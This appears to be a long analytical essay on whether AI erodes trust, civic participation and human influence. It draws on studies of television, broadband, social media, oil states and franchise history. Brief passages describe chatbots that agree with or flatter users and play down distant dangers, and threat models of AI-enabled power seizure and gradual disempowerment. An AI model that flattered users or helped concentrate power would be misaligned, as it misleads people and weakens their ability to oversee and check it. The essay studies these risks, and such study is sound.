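A larger difficulty is that chatbots and officials do different jobs, and Project Liberty itself calls the comparison "apples-to-oranges". If a woman wants to build an extension that would block her neighbour's light, a chatbot can help her write the application and help him write the objection, and both may feel that it acted in their interests. The planning officer has to disappoint one of them, and would be failing at the job by always acting in the applicant's best interest. Chatbots also tend to agree with their users, which may lead people to trust their advice more than they should.

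Polling about AI as an industry is much less favorable. *AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026) ranked AI the tenth most distrusted of the 198 categories that the polling company Morning Consult tracks, and found that trust was falling as use rose. Someone can trust the chatbot they use every day while distrusting the industry, much as many Americans like their own member of Congress but dislike Congress as a whole. The Collective Intelligence Project found that people trusted chatbots more than the companies that build them. But a company can quickly change how its chatbot behaves, so anyone who distrusts the company has some reason to be wary of the chatbot.

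None of these figures shows that chatbots have reduced trust in governments, which was low long before chatbots were in use. According to Putnam, the share of Americans who trusted the government in Washington only some of the time or almost never rose from 30% in 1966 to 75% in 1992. Low trust in officials may make people more willing to ask a chatbot, or chatbots may make officials look slow and unhelpful by comparison. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would have to follow people from before they began using AI.

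The surveys also don't show whether people who use chatbots come to trust other people less. Zhao and colleagues' experiment, in which ChatGPT users gave up AI for two weeks, could have included the standard question of whether most people can be trusted, but 625 participants would have been too few. If about a third of people say yes, a simple comparison would need roughly 4,000 people in each group to reliably detect a change of three percentage points. Two weeks may also be too short for such a settled attitude to change.

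AI could lower trust without reducing contact between people. A man who loses money to a caller using AI to imitate his daughter's voice may become suspicious of every unexpected call, even if he sees his friends as often as before. Hartzog and Silbey argue that AI erodes the legitimacy of institutions, and their argument doesn't depend on people losing friendships.

### When distrust is correct

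Lower trust in an institution is harmful when the institution deserves more trust than it gets. Suppose a landlord wrongly keeps a tenant's £1,000 deposit, and going to court would cost her £100 in fees and time, which she wouldn't get back. Claiming is worthwhile if her chance of winning is above 10%. If the court is fair and she has a 90% chance of winning, the claim is worth £800 on average. If she wrongly believes that the court always sides with landlords, she doesn't claim and gives up that expected gain. Other tenants lose too, because landlords who never face claims have less reason to return deposits.

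If the court really does side with landlords 95% of the time, the tenant is right to distrust it and would lose £50 on average by bringing a claim. Persuading her to trust the court would make her worse off and hide the problem. She would do better to join other tenants in demanding a fairer court, which would require her to trust them.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued that societies should aim for well-placed trust, not simply more trust. In the Post Office scandal, for example, the branch managers would have been safer if judges had doubted the software's records sooner. Putnam accepted that Vietnam and Watergate may have driven some of the fall in Americans' trust in their government. To that extent, the fall was a reasonable response to what people had learned about the government.

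A fall in trust reported in surveys is not enough to show that AI has damaged an institution. Researchers would also need to check whether the institution had got worse, for example by looking at how often courts' decisions are overturned on appeal or how many burglaries the police solve. If performance held steady while trust fell fastest among heavy chatbot users, that would be a reason for concern, unless those users had learned from chatbots that their local police do in fact solve few burglaries. In that case, the fall in trust would mean that people were better informed.

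## What television, broadband and social media did to civic life

No study has yet followed people over time to see whether heavier AI use weakens their civic life. Economists have tested that link for older technologies that also took up time people might have spent together. One is television, which Putnam blamed for part of the decline of American clubs. Comparing heavy viewers with light ones can't show whether he was right, because people in a village with no clubs may watch television because there is little else to do. The best studies instead use accidents of geography or history that gave some people more access to a technology than others, for reasons unrelated to their social lives.

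### Television in Javanese villages

On the Indonesian island of Java, mountains block television signals to some villages but not to others nearby. Olken's *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?* (2009) used this difference to compare about 600 villages, which could receive an average of five of the nine channels he asked about. Before private television reached the area in 1993, villages that later had good reception were broadly similar to the rest in their schools, mosques and sports groups.

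For each extra channel, villagers spent about 14 more minutes a day on television and radio. Olken couldn't separate the two, because both signals tend to be strong in the same places. Each extra channel was also associated with about 7% fewer social groups, or 12 fewer in an average village with 179 groups. Neighbourhood associations, school committees and savings clubs declined, while religious study groups hardly changed. People don't seem to have replaced these groups with informal meetings, since visits between friends and neighbours, if anything, also fell.

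Local leaders' reports suggest that attendance at group meetings fell by about 11% for each additional channel, or roughly one meeting per adult every three months. Villagers' own reports suggest a fall of about 4%, which could be due to chance. Each additional channel also added about 21 hours of viewing and listening over the same three months. If a meeting lasts two hours, only about a tenth of that time would otherwise have been spent in meetings. A technology can therefore weaken local groups even if people would have spent most of that time on something else.

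Trust fell too. 25% of villagers said that people in general could be trusted, and each extra channel lowered this by 3.6 percentage points. Trust in people from the same village fell by 5.3 points, but trust in immediate neighbours fell by only 1.2, which could be due to chance. Olken takes this decline as a sign that television and radio did more than use up time. The programmes may have made viewers warier, in which case part of the effect wouldn't carry over to a technology with different content.

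Olken could also check whether less participation led to worse government, because every village in the study was building a road with public money. His staff attended the open meetings where villagers planned the road and checked the spending, and engineers dug samples from the finished surface to estimate its actual cost. Attendance fell by about 3% for each extra television channel, but just as many people spoke, and they raised corruption problems just as often. On average, villages claimed to have spent roughly a quarter more than the engineers estimated, and this gap was no larger where television reception was better.

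This result suggests that institutions don't necessarily suffer when participation falls. In a separate experiment in the same villages, Olken found that inviting more people to the meetings did little to reduce the missing money, while the certainty of a government audit reduced it by about eight percentage points. Outside inspectors can check a road without the villagers' help, but a strike can't happen unless workers take part. The television study can't show whether television affected voting, because 99% of the villagers said they had voted in the last national election.

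### Entertainment television in Italy

Silvio Berlusconi's television network, Mediaset, reached some parts of Italy earlier than others in the early 1980s. *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2019) found that people with access before 1985 were more likely to vote for his party in 1994, when he first ran for office, and that the difference lasted for five elections. The network showed only light entertainment before 1985, so those early programmes can't have included campaign messages for him.

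The effect came from the very young and the elderly, who watched most. People who had grown up with the channels were also less civic-minded as adults and scored lower on measures of cognitive ability. The study didn't measure how much time they had spent with other people, so these differences may come from what they watched or from what they missed while watching. Viewers who had come to like the channels for their entertainment may also have watched more of Mediaset's news after its owner entered politics.

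Studies of AI that last a few weeks or a year could miss an effect of this kind, since a child who was eight in Italy in 1984 first voted in a national election about ten years later. The Italian case also suggests that a company can gain political influence from a product that starts with no political content, if people keep using it after the content changes.

### Broadband in Britain, Germany and Italy

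The British telephone network dates from the 1930s, when the distance between a house and its local exchange made no difference to the quality of a call. Broadband later ran over the same copper wires, but its speed fell by about half over the first two kilometres. *Broadband Internet and social capital* (Geraci, Nardotto and colleagues, 2022) combined a map of the exchanges with repeated surveys of the same people up to 2017. After broadband took off in 2005, people who lived close to an exchange became less likely to take part in organisations, compared with people who lived further away. The gap in participation between the two groups had not been widening before then.

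| What people did or believed | Share of people | Change from living 1.8 km closer to the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Took part in any of six kinds of organisation | 28% | 4.7% lower |
| Took part in a political party | 2.8% | 19% lower |
| Took part in a voluntary service group | 5.2% | 10.3% lower |
| Took part in a trade union | 15% | 3.6% lower, on weak evidence |
| Met friends at least weekly | 46% | No clear change |
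| Talked to neighbours at least weekly | 39% | No clear change |
| Thought most people can be trusted | 38% | No clear change |

The changes are relative to the original share, so the fall for political parties is about half a percentage point. In total, Geraci and colleagues estimate that faster connections led about 450,000 people to stop taking part in organisations or never start. The effect on people who used broadband may have been larger than the table shows, because some people who lived near an exchange didn't subscribe.

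The study found no detectable effect of broadband on weekly meetings with friends, and the estimate is precise enough to be informative. If broadband had reduced the share of people who met friends weekly in the same proportion as it reduced membership, that share would have fallen by about two percentage points. The study's margin of error rules out a fall of more than about one. However, the data on friends, neighbours and trust end in 2008, before most people had smartphones.

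Broadband therefore weakened organised civic life while leaving friendships much as they were. Studies of AI that measure only loneliness or time with friends could miss a similar decline in civic life, because a woman who stops going to her party's monthly meeting may still see her closest friends every weekend.

The pattern isn't universal. In parts of East Germany, the state telephone company had installed glass fibre that turned out to be incompatible with the usual broadband equipment, so those areas went without fast internet for years. Bauernschuster and colleagues (2014) compared them with better-connected areas and found no significant effect on political engagement or volunteering. Geraci and colleagues suggest that Germans used the internet more for keeping in touch and following public affairs, while Britons used it more for shopping and games. This is plausible but speculative,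 since the two countries differ in many other ways.

The effect of broadband on voting in Italy changed over time. In *Politics 2.0*, Campante, Durante and Sobbrio (2018) studied municipalities from 1996 to 2013, where the layout of the old telephone network made some places cheaper to connect than others. Broadband substantially reduced turnout in parliamentary elections up to 2008. The researchers traced this early fall mainly to voters with extreme views, who stopped voting for the existing parties. But broadband also encouraged other kinds of participation, including local protest groups that organised online.

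Many of those groups then joined the Five Star Movement, a party the comedian Beppe Grillo helped found in 2009. It won about a quarter of the vote in 2013, and by then the fall in turnout had largely reversed. A researcher who looked only at the 2008 parliamentary elections would have concluded that broadband made Italians less politically active, and would have missed the protest groups and the party that grew out of them.

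### VK and the Russian protests of 2011

Social media users can answer one another, unlike television viewers. In December 2011, thousands of Russians protested against fraud in a parliamentary election. *Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020) examines whether VK, the country's most popular social network, contributed to the protests. Pavel Durov launched VK in 2006, the year he graduated from Saint Petersburg State University. Its first users were mostly students there, and their friends and relatives back home soon joined, so a city that happened to send many students to the university while Durov was there adopted VK sooner than one that sent them a few years earlier or later.

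From these differences, Enikolopov and colleagues estimated that 10% more VK users in a city raised the chance of a protest by 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19%. The size of these effects is now less certain. In an *Online Corrigendum to “Social Media and Protest Participation”* (2023), they reported that they had used the wrong coordinates for 58 of the 625 cities. With the correct coordinates, a city's distances from Moscow and from Saint Petersburg were so closely correlated that the analysis could barely separate their effects, and the home cities of Durov's fellow students no longer reliably predicted how many people used VK.

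The researchers regard this as a technical fault and fixed it by using driving distances instead of straight-line ones, which left their conclusions unchanged. Their explanation is reasonable, because leaving out either of the two distances also restores the results. However, they chose the fix after the original method had failed. The corrected data still show that cities that sent more students in Durov's years were more likely to have a protest. But in a simple comparison of similar cities, 10% more VK users was associated with a rise of only about 0.6 percentage points in the chance of a protest, so the estimate of 4.6 may well be too high.

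The evidence on how VK helped is more useful for thinking about AI. VK seems to have made it easier for people who were already angry to act together. It did not turn people against the government. Where more people used VK, the ruling party won more votes, and residents surveyed shortly before the election were less likely to say they would protest. Activists set up a VK group for almost every city that had a protest, to share details such as the time and place. Protests were smaller where users were split between VK and Facebook, although news of the fraud circulated on both. VK also made no measurable difference to protests until its share of users passed a certain level, which is consistent with threshold models.

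Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova's *Social media and protest participation* (2023), a later summary of the research, warns that the result may not hold elsewhere. The protests surprised the Russian government, and a better-prepared one could have censored the groups. Chinese censors were already deleting posts about collective action in 2011.

### Paying people to leave Facebook

Experiments can measure the effects of social media on individuals more directly. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid randomly chosen Americans $102 to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. This freed about an hour a day, which people spent partly with friends and family and partly watching television alone. Geraci and colleagues cite the result as evidence that Facebook use displaces face-to-face socialising, an effect their own study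 did not find for broadband.

Leaving Facebook also made people less informed about the news, by about 0.19 standard deviations, though it made their political views less polarised. It had no detectable effect on voter turnout.

A much larger team, which included researchers at Facebook's parent company, Meta, ran a similar experiment before the 2020 presidential election. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (2024) covers about 20,000 Facebook users and 15,000 Instagram users, some of whom gave up their accounts for six weeks. Those who did took part in politics less, mainly because they did less online. Giving up Facebook had no significant effect on the main measure of knowledge, although further analysis suggests that people knew less about general news. The effect on turnout was close to zero, with a narrow margin of error.

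These results don't contradict the Russian study. In 2020, someone who gave up Facebook could still hear about a rally from friends who had kept their accounts. If nobody in the city had used social media, there might have been no rally. Experiments on individuals, including the trial in which ChatGPT users gave up AI for two weeks, can't detect such effects on a whole community. Olken's method comes closer because entire villages received the extra channels, and when a savings club closed, people who never watched television lost it too.

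### What carries over to AI

We can apply this evidence to AI by treating it as another way to spend an evening. Olken's estimates imply that each extra minute a day of television and radio reduced the number of kinds of group activity a villager joined by 0.3%. At that rate, 15 minutes a day with a chatbot would reduce it by 4.5%, roughly equivalent to one person in five giving up one activity. The effect of lost time alone is probably smaller for AI, because an American who closes ChatGPT in 2026 is more likely to open another app than to go to a neighbourhood meeting, as a Javanese villager who turned off the television in 2003 might have done.

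However, a minute of AI use may do more harm than a minute of television when it replaces a conversation. A villager with nine channels still needed a neighbour to explain a letter from the tax office, but an AI assistant can now explain it. Search engines already answered many practical questions in the 2000s, and Britons with faster connections talked to their neighbours as often as before. That result is only mildly reassuring, because a search engine couldn't read the letter and suggest a reply.

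AI can also affect social contact at work, which the older technologies mostly did not. People watched television at home in their free time. Geraci and colleagues found no significant effect of broadband on professional associations, and suggest this is because people take part in them through work. Office workers use AI assistants during the working day, so the effect on workplace ties and union organising could be larger than any effect found in the studies of television or home broadband.

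The effect of AI companions is harder to predict from this evidence. Broadband reduced membership of organisations but not friendships, whereas companions compete most directly with close friends. A man might spend Tuesday evening with a companion instead of phoning his brother, and still go to choir on Thursday. That would harm his relationship with his brother but might have little effect on civic life. If his brother drives him to choir, however, he could stop going to choir as well.

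Chatbots also lack VK's ability to put users in touch with one another, which made it useful to protesters. Unlike television, chatbots reply to each user, but television viewers at least watched the same programmes and could talk about them the next day. Unless companies build ways for users to find one another, AI is less likely than social media to make up for the contact it displaces. People can still organise on social media, so this matters most if chatbots draw them away from it.

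Italy's experience with broadband suggests that AI's early effects may not be permanent. About a decade passed between the spread of broadband in Italy and the Five Star Movement's success in 2013, and ChatGPT is only four years old. Unions, parties or protest groups may learn to use AI in ways nobody has thought of yet. Employers and governments may do the same, and none of the older studies can show who would adapt faster.

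Researchers will also find it harder to use these methods for AI. Anyone with a phone can open a chatbot, so mountains and copper wire don't create differences in access between otherwise similar towns. The nearest equivalent may be a sudden withdrawal, such as the closure of AI characters on Chinese apps in July 2026. Earlier, in spring 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks after an order from the country's data protection authority. But few Italians relied on it then, and four weeks is too short for a choir or a party branch to win back lost members. A longer withdrawal today, confined to some regions, would be far more informative.

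## Why human influence may depend on human participation

Television and broadband took up people's time, but neither could do their jobs. A Javanese farmer who skipped village meetings to watch television still grew rice and paid taxes, so his government still had reasons to keep him healthy and reasonably content. AI may eventually do the work of farmers, tax inspectors and soldiers. People could then lose influence over their societies even if they kept all their friends and no AI system ever tried to seize power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues set out the best-known version of this theory in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Nobody can test its prediction yet, but there is some historical evidence about its premises.

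### How institutions come to serve people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions currently serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company. Institutions also depend on people, which gives those in charge a reason to look after them. A factory owner who cares nothing for her workers still loses money when they are ill, and a government that taxes their wages gains from teaching their children to read. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence matters more than deliberate steering, and think we overlook it because no society has ever been without it.

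AI could weaken both kinds of influence. If machines make the shoes, the factory owner loses no money when townspeople fall ill. Townspeople without wages also can't threaten to stop buying the shoes, because they can no longer afford them. Kulveit and colleagues apply this reasoning to the economy, culture and the state.

| | What it needs from people now | What could replace them | What people could no longer do |
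|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Work and spending | AI workers, and companies that sell mainly to each other | Strike or boycott effectively |
| Culture | Authors, audiences and people who pass ideas on | AI systems that write, recommend and read | Let harmful ideas die out |
| State | Taxes, officials and soldiers | Taxes on AI companies, automated offices and policing | Refuse to pay, serve or obey |

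Cultural ideas have always depended on human followers to survive, which limits how much they can harm those followers. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbade sex, had several thousand members in nineteenth-century America and now have only a handful. If AI systems produced and consumed most writing and video, a belief could keep spreading even if it ruined the people who held it.

People might live comfortably on investments or state payments while having less and less say in what the economy produces, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI companies outbid people for land and energy, and some people can't afford necessities. Wages might rise for years before either happens. In one model the researchers adapt, wages grow while some tasks still require people, then collapse shortly before AI can do everything. Rising wages are therefore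 only weak evidence against the theory.

This outcome can happen even if nobody wants it. Suppose ten companies can each gain £5 million a year by letting AI make decisions without human approval, but each company that does so costs every one of the ten, itself included, £1 million a year. Dropping human approval leaves a company £4 million a year better off, whatever the others do. But if all ten drop it, each ends up £5 million a year worse off than if none had. An enforceable agreement would solve the problem, so the theory depends on people failing to reach one.

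Voters could ask their government to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues object that the government would then no longer depend on people for money, and people would depend on it instead. They also expect AI companies to use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion. But voters who still control their government could restrain the companies before they grew too powerful to tax. The theory doesn't establish whether voters would do so in time.

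### Where companionship fits

Companionship is a small part of this theory, one of several reasons people will bring AI into their culture. Kulveit and colleagues observe that most people can't get limitless affection, patience and understanding from others, while AI can supply them readily. They imagine AI systems becoming people's colleagues, advisers, partners and therapists. They call this "not obviously bad in and of itself", but think it would leave people less able to steer how their culture changes. A teenager who asks her friends whether a joke was cruel helps settle what her group finds acceptable. If she asks an AI companion instead, some of her friends' influence over the answer passes to the company that trained it.

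Kulveit and colleagues also warn that people may find it harder to coordinate if governments use AI to influence culture and behaviour. They don't claim that companions will keep people apart. If AI use does reduce contact between people, that would be another reason to expect weak resistance, but the evidence so far suggests that the reduction is small.

Others have described how individual reliance on AI might grow into a wider loss of influence. Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, predicts that people who leave decisions and even social care to AI will gradually lose the skills involved. Sharma and colleagues, who looked for disempowering conversations with Claude, expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If the teams that win work are those whose human members mostly approve the AI's suggestions, more and more of the economy could reflect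 values those people don't hold.

Attachment to AI could also affect politics directly. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) expects AI's entry into close relationships to lead some people to defend it and others to resist it. A small example of the first reaction came in August 2025, when OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o. Users who had grown attached to the model protested online, and within days the company restored it for paying customers. These users showed that people attached to an AI can act together, although they were demanding more access to a company's product.

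### How much income still goes to workers

If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, labour's share of national income should fall. Kulveit and colleagues use the Penn World Table, an international data set, to put the American share at about 60%, and they describe it as remarkably stable for over a century. The share is about 50% on a narrower measure that counts only employees' pay and benefits.

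The broader figure includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their work, so the two figures don't show a fall from 60% to 50%. The narrower share was about 58% in 1970, and most of its decline came before ChatGPT. AI may have contributed to the recent decline, but the figure alone can't show whether it did.

Total pay can rise even as labour's share of national income falls. If national income doubled while that share fell from 50% to 40%, total pay would rise by 60%. Workers would be richer, but companies would depend on them for a smaller part of their output. The share is also a poor measure of leverage, since a few technicians might be able to halt an automated system while earning only a tiny fraction of national income.

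### What oil states suggest

Rentier states, which get much of their revenue from a resource such as oil, are the nearest existing examples of governments that don't need their citizens' work. Many have poor and badly governed populations, a pattern economists call the resource curse. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that AI could put governments everywhere in a similar position. Spending on schools partly pays for itself, because educated people earn more and pay more tax. If AI did their jobs, a government would get a better return from power stations and data centres than from schools.

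Drago and Laine think AI could be worse than oil, because oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, and because oil states still need people to run the wells, offices and army. They suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country, compared with roughly 30% from oil in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. A rise in corporate taxes would be ambiguous, however, since it could also mean that voters had made AI companies pay for public services.

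Rulers who don't need people's taxes may still spend money on people they fear. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with oil and gas income of about $8,000 a person. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births to 9, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog explain such differences by the threats that rulers think they face. When Sultan Qaboos took power in Oman in 1970, he was fighting a rebellion in the province of Dhofar.

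Political scientists disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, concludes that oil helps authoritarian governments survive. Since 1960, no country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico has successfully moved from authoritarian rule to democracy. The usual explanation is that governments with oil money can tax people less and so face fewer demands. Ross describes a field experiment with 1,863 Indonesian villagers that supports part of this explanation. Villagers monitored officials more closely when the experiment made them think about taxation, but not when it presented public money as a windfall.

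Haber and Menaldo (2011), by contrast, found no sign in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* that oil or minerals made countries less democratic. Comparing countries such as Saudi Arabia and Denmark can mislead because they differ in many ways besides oil, so the study followed each country over time, using data that went back to 1800.

*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalysed the same data and found that the result depended on the period. From 1940 to 1980, authoritarian countries with and without oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without oil became democratic more than twice as often as those with it. Andersen and Ross attributed the change to governments seizing their oil industries in the 1970s, because most of the profits had previously gone to foreign companies. They also criticised Haber and Menaldo for counting oil states that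 became slightly more democratic as evidence against the resource curse, even though countries without oil had democratised much more.

Andersen and Ross have the stronger case for the years since 1980. Short-term changes in oil income still don't predict changes in democracy. Ross suggests this is because rulers need years of high revenue to build loyal support. This is plausible, but Brooks and Kurtz, in *Oil "Rents" and Political Development*, judge that researchers may be further from agreement than a decade or more earlier.

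The evidence is mixed on whether oil damages countries that are already democratic, which is a more relevant question for AI. Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu (2026), in *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse*, studied Brazilian towns that received offshore oil royalties more or less at random, and found that the money helped mayors win re-election where institutions were weak. Masi and colleagues (2024) found that resource income reduced governments' ability to collect taxes, but not where institutions limited the executive's power. Swenson and Schmoll, in *Ballots over Barrels*, report that Guyana's huge oil discovery has not transformed its politics in the way the resource curse predicts.

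This evidence suggests that oil money strengthens whoever already holds power, and that courts and elections can limit the damage if they are strong before the money arrives. Norway had strong courts and elections before it found oil. But its government still needed Norwegians as taxpayers, teachers and soldiers, so we can't learn from Norway what would happen if a democratic government didn't need its citizens in these roles.

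The history of oil also suggests that it matters who receives the profits from AI. When foreign companies kept most of the oil money, authoritarian governments with oil were no less likely to become democratic than those without it. If private companies keep most of the income from AI, governments may not become rentiers. The danger would then be that the companies gain enough power over governments to avoid taxes or regulation.

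### Whether people won the vote because others needed them

Kulveit and colleagues also claim that states extended political rights partly because they needed educated workers and motivated soldiers. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson gave a related explanation in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), but emphasised the fear of revolution. In their account, the rich could have offered the poor money instead of votes, but the poor had reason to expect the payments to stop once the unrest was over.

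Suppose the rich can afford to give each worker £10 a year, and each worker would gain £60 over the next decade from a revolt. If workers can threaten to revolt in only one of those ten years, they expect to receive only £10 in total, so they revolt. If they have the vote, they can secure £10 every year, or £100 in total, so they don't need to revolt.

Acemoglu and Robinson's theory gives some reason for optimism about AI, because it treats the vote as a way for workers to make temporary leverage permanent. If the vote lost its force as soon as workers could no longer threaten revolt, it would have been no better than a promise of money. But they also argue that elites sometimes overthrow democracy when it costs them enough and they have the means, as in several Latin American coups.

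There is good evidence that unrest helped bring about parliamentary reform in Britain. In 1830 and 1831, farm labourers in southern England rioted and smashed the threshing machines that were taking their winter work. The economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found in 2015 that constituencies close to the riots were more likely to elect supporters of reform in 1831. The resulting Reform Act of 1832 gave most of the rioters nothing, and many farm labourers could not vote until 1884. But machines were already replacing these men, so their influence came from the disorder they could cause rather than from their employers' need for them. People who lose their jobs to AI might keep this leverage unless AI also makes riots easy to prevent.

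Other explanations for the extension of the vote don't involve leverage. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argued in 2004 that much of the British elite wanted a wider electorate because politicians would then have to win votes with clean water and sewers instead of favours for a few. Parties also extended the vote to gain an advantage over their rivals. In a 2009 study of many countries, Adam Przeworski concluded that unrest best explained why poorer men got the vote, while competition between parties best explained why women did. Britain gave some women the vote in 1918, after women's wartime munitions work, but it excluded those under 30, although they had made many of the shells.

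Being needed also did not protect people who couldn't refuse to work. Cotton growers in the American South depended on Black workers, but between 1890 and 1908 Southern states took the vote from nearly all Black citizens. In Louisiana the number of registered Black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904. The growers' need for labour gave them a reason to stop workers from leaving or organising. Kulveit and colleagues therefore overstate how much being needed has protected people in the past. Even so, people who aren't needed would have one less way to defend themselves.

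### The many hands that power has needed

Rulers have also needed people to carry out their orders. In its constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its AI model to behave, Anthropic notes that people who tried to seize power illegitimately have needed soldiers, officials and ordinary citizens to cooperate, and that enough refusals could stop them. Advanced AI could remove this check by doing these people's work.

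A failed coup in Germany in March 1920 shows how people can check power by refusing to cooperate. Rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. Civil servants refused to carry out his orders, the central bank refused to give him money, and a general strike shut down much of the country. Kapp gave up after four days. But refusal had also helped the coup begin, because army commanders would not order their troops to fire on the rebels.

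Anthropic wants Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that an illegitimate seizure of power requires, and to refuse to help anyone seize power this way, including Anthropic. Suppose a coup needs 100 people to obey, and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing. The chance that they all obey is about 0.6% (0.95^100). If the plotters instead use 100 copies of one AI model, and the copies all make the same decision, the chance that they all obey is 95%. Real soldiers influence one another too, so this example exaggerates the difference. A model that reliably refused would be a better safeguard than frightened conscripts, but anyone able to retrain it could remove that safeguard from every copy at once.

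Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, objects that Anthropic focuses on the dangers of centralised power and largely dismisses the dangers of a society too weak to coordinate. The ten companies that would all lose by dropping human approval illustrate his concern, because they need an authority strong enough to enforce an agreement.

### Which people would lose power

Some critics accept that most people could lose influence but doubt that everyone would. Tom Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, points out that people own the companies and machines. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners, and if they do, governments can tax those wages heavily. He also doubts that the few dozen people who run the leading countries and AI companies would let themselves lose power through competition when they could ask a truthful AI to warn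 them. He guesses that extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that doesn't do what people want is ten times more likely than all humans losing power even though AI does what they want.

Whether humans as a group still receive all income might not matter much to most people. The poorer half of American households own about 2.5% of household wealth. If wages disappeared and income went to owners in proportion to their wealth, humans would still receive all of it, but that half would receive about 2.5%.

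Defenders of the theory reply that people can own something without controlling it. People who live on investments depend on courts and police to protect their property, and unlike workers they can't earn the money back if someone takes it. Defenders also compare future owners to the British king, who has no say in how officials spend the taxes they collect in his name. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because English kings noticed they were losing power. Parliament's supporters beheaded one in 1649, and another fled the country in 1688.

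Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on global problems, raised the point about ownership in an interview with David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors. Duvenaud argued that competition would remain a problem even if everyone had an AI that served them faithfully. In the example of the ten companies, a faithful AI would advise each company to drop human approval unless the AI could arrange an agreement with the others. Davidson expects such agreements to be fairly easy to reach, because only a few countries and companies lead in AI and they deal with each other repeatedly.

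Davidson also describes a version of gradual disempowerment that he finds more convincing. Many companies compete to sell AI systems, and customers prefer those that flatter them and play down distant dangers. People who want truthful systems can still buy them, but fewer and fewer people do. Companions and flattering chatbots play a larger part in this scenario than in Kulveit and colleagues' account, because people would lose the will to resist as well as the means.

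Jedlička objects that theories of gradual disempowerment include the feedback that worsens it but leave out the feedback that could correct it. People have often fought over new technology, from the English textile workers who broke power looms in 1811 to the Hollywood writers who struck in 2023. He expects similar conflicts over AI, with different results in Europe, China and the United States because their institutions differ. Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt but expect AI surveillance and policing to prevent it. Jedlička's objection is therefore strongest for the next few years, while most police officers and soldiers are still human.

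*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes giving AI agents a form of corporate identity, offers a simpler answer. Governments can tax the gains from automation and direct the money to people who lose their jobs, and people will still be able to vote and regulate AI. This reasonably describes what democracies could do now, but it doesn't address the worry that votes may count for less once a government needs nothing from its voters.

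### People who have influence without working

Retired people seem to contradict the theory. Most do no paid work, so they can't strike, but politicians are reluctant to cut their pensions. In the 2024 American election, about three quarters of citizens aged 65 and over voted, compared with under half of those aged 18 to 24. In 2005, President George W. Bush proposed moving part of Social Security into private accounts, soon after his re-election and while his party controlled Congress. He promised not to change benefits for people who were already retired, but the plan was still so unpopular that Congress never voted on it.

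Pensioners have won concessions even from a government that was becoming less democratic and had plenty of oil money. In January 2005 Russia replaced benefits such as free public transport with small cash payments. Pensioners blocked roads in several cities, and the government raised pensions and restored many of the travel discounts. The pensioners had no work to withhold, and the state didn't depend on their taxes.

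However, pensioners rely on institutions that other people run. Workers pay most of the taxes that fund state pensions, and they support those pensions partly because they expect to grow old themselves. Election officials count pensioners' votes, and the police who faced the Russian protesters had pensioners in their own families. When these institutions fail, the vote may not be enough to protect pensioners. In 1996, when the Russian state was struggling to collect taxes, it fell months behind on pensions owed to millions of people.

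If AI did nearly all the work, most adults would be in the position of pensioners. They would have far more votes than pensioners do today, and they wouldn't be an idle minority whom workers might resent supporting. But they would no longer have working relatives and neighbours who staffed the tax offices and police stations and could stop work if a government ignored an election. Pensioners can keep their influence without working, but that doesn't show that people could keep theirs if nobody worked.

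Losing work also differs from losing power for good. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the rules and replace the people in charge. Under its definition, people are permanently disempowered only if they lose both their influence and any realistic means of restoring it. For a country of pensioners, that would depend on whether a government that controlled the AI running the police, the tax system and the power grid would still have to leave office after losing an election.

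## Shared institutions or personal AI representatives

If AI did nearly all the work, people would still need ways to settle disputes, divide money and remove bad governments. They could try to keep running courts, elections and unions together. Or each person could have a personal AI representative, an agent that negotiates, votes or argues for them. A woman without a job can't strike, but her agent might bargain with her landlord or the power company as skilfully as their lawyers do. If that worked, losing contact with each other would weaken people's influence much less, because their agents could organise for them.

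### Hartzog and Silbey's argument

Hartzog and Silbey (2025), in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, call AI a "death sentence" for civic institutions such as the rule of law, universities and the free press, even when people use it as its makers intend. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Institutions stay legitimate and adapt through everyday dealings between people.
2. AI erodes the expertise that institutions build up and pass on.
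3. AI cuts short decisions that people ought to argue over.
4. AI isolates people from one another.
5. Institutions that rely on AI therefore lose legitimacy and the ability to change, and eventually fail.

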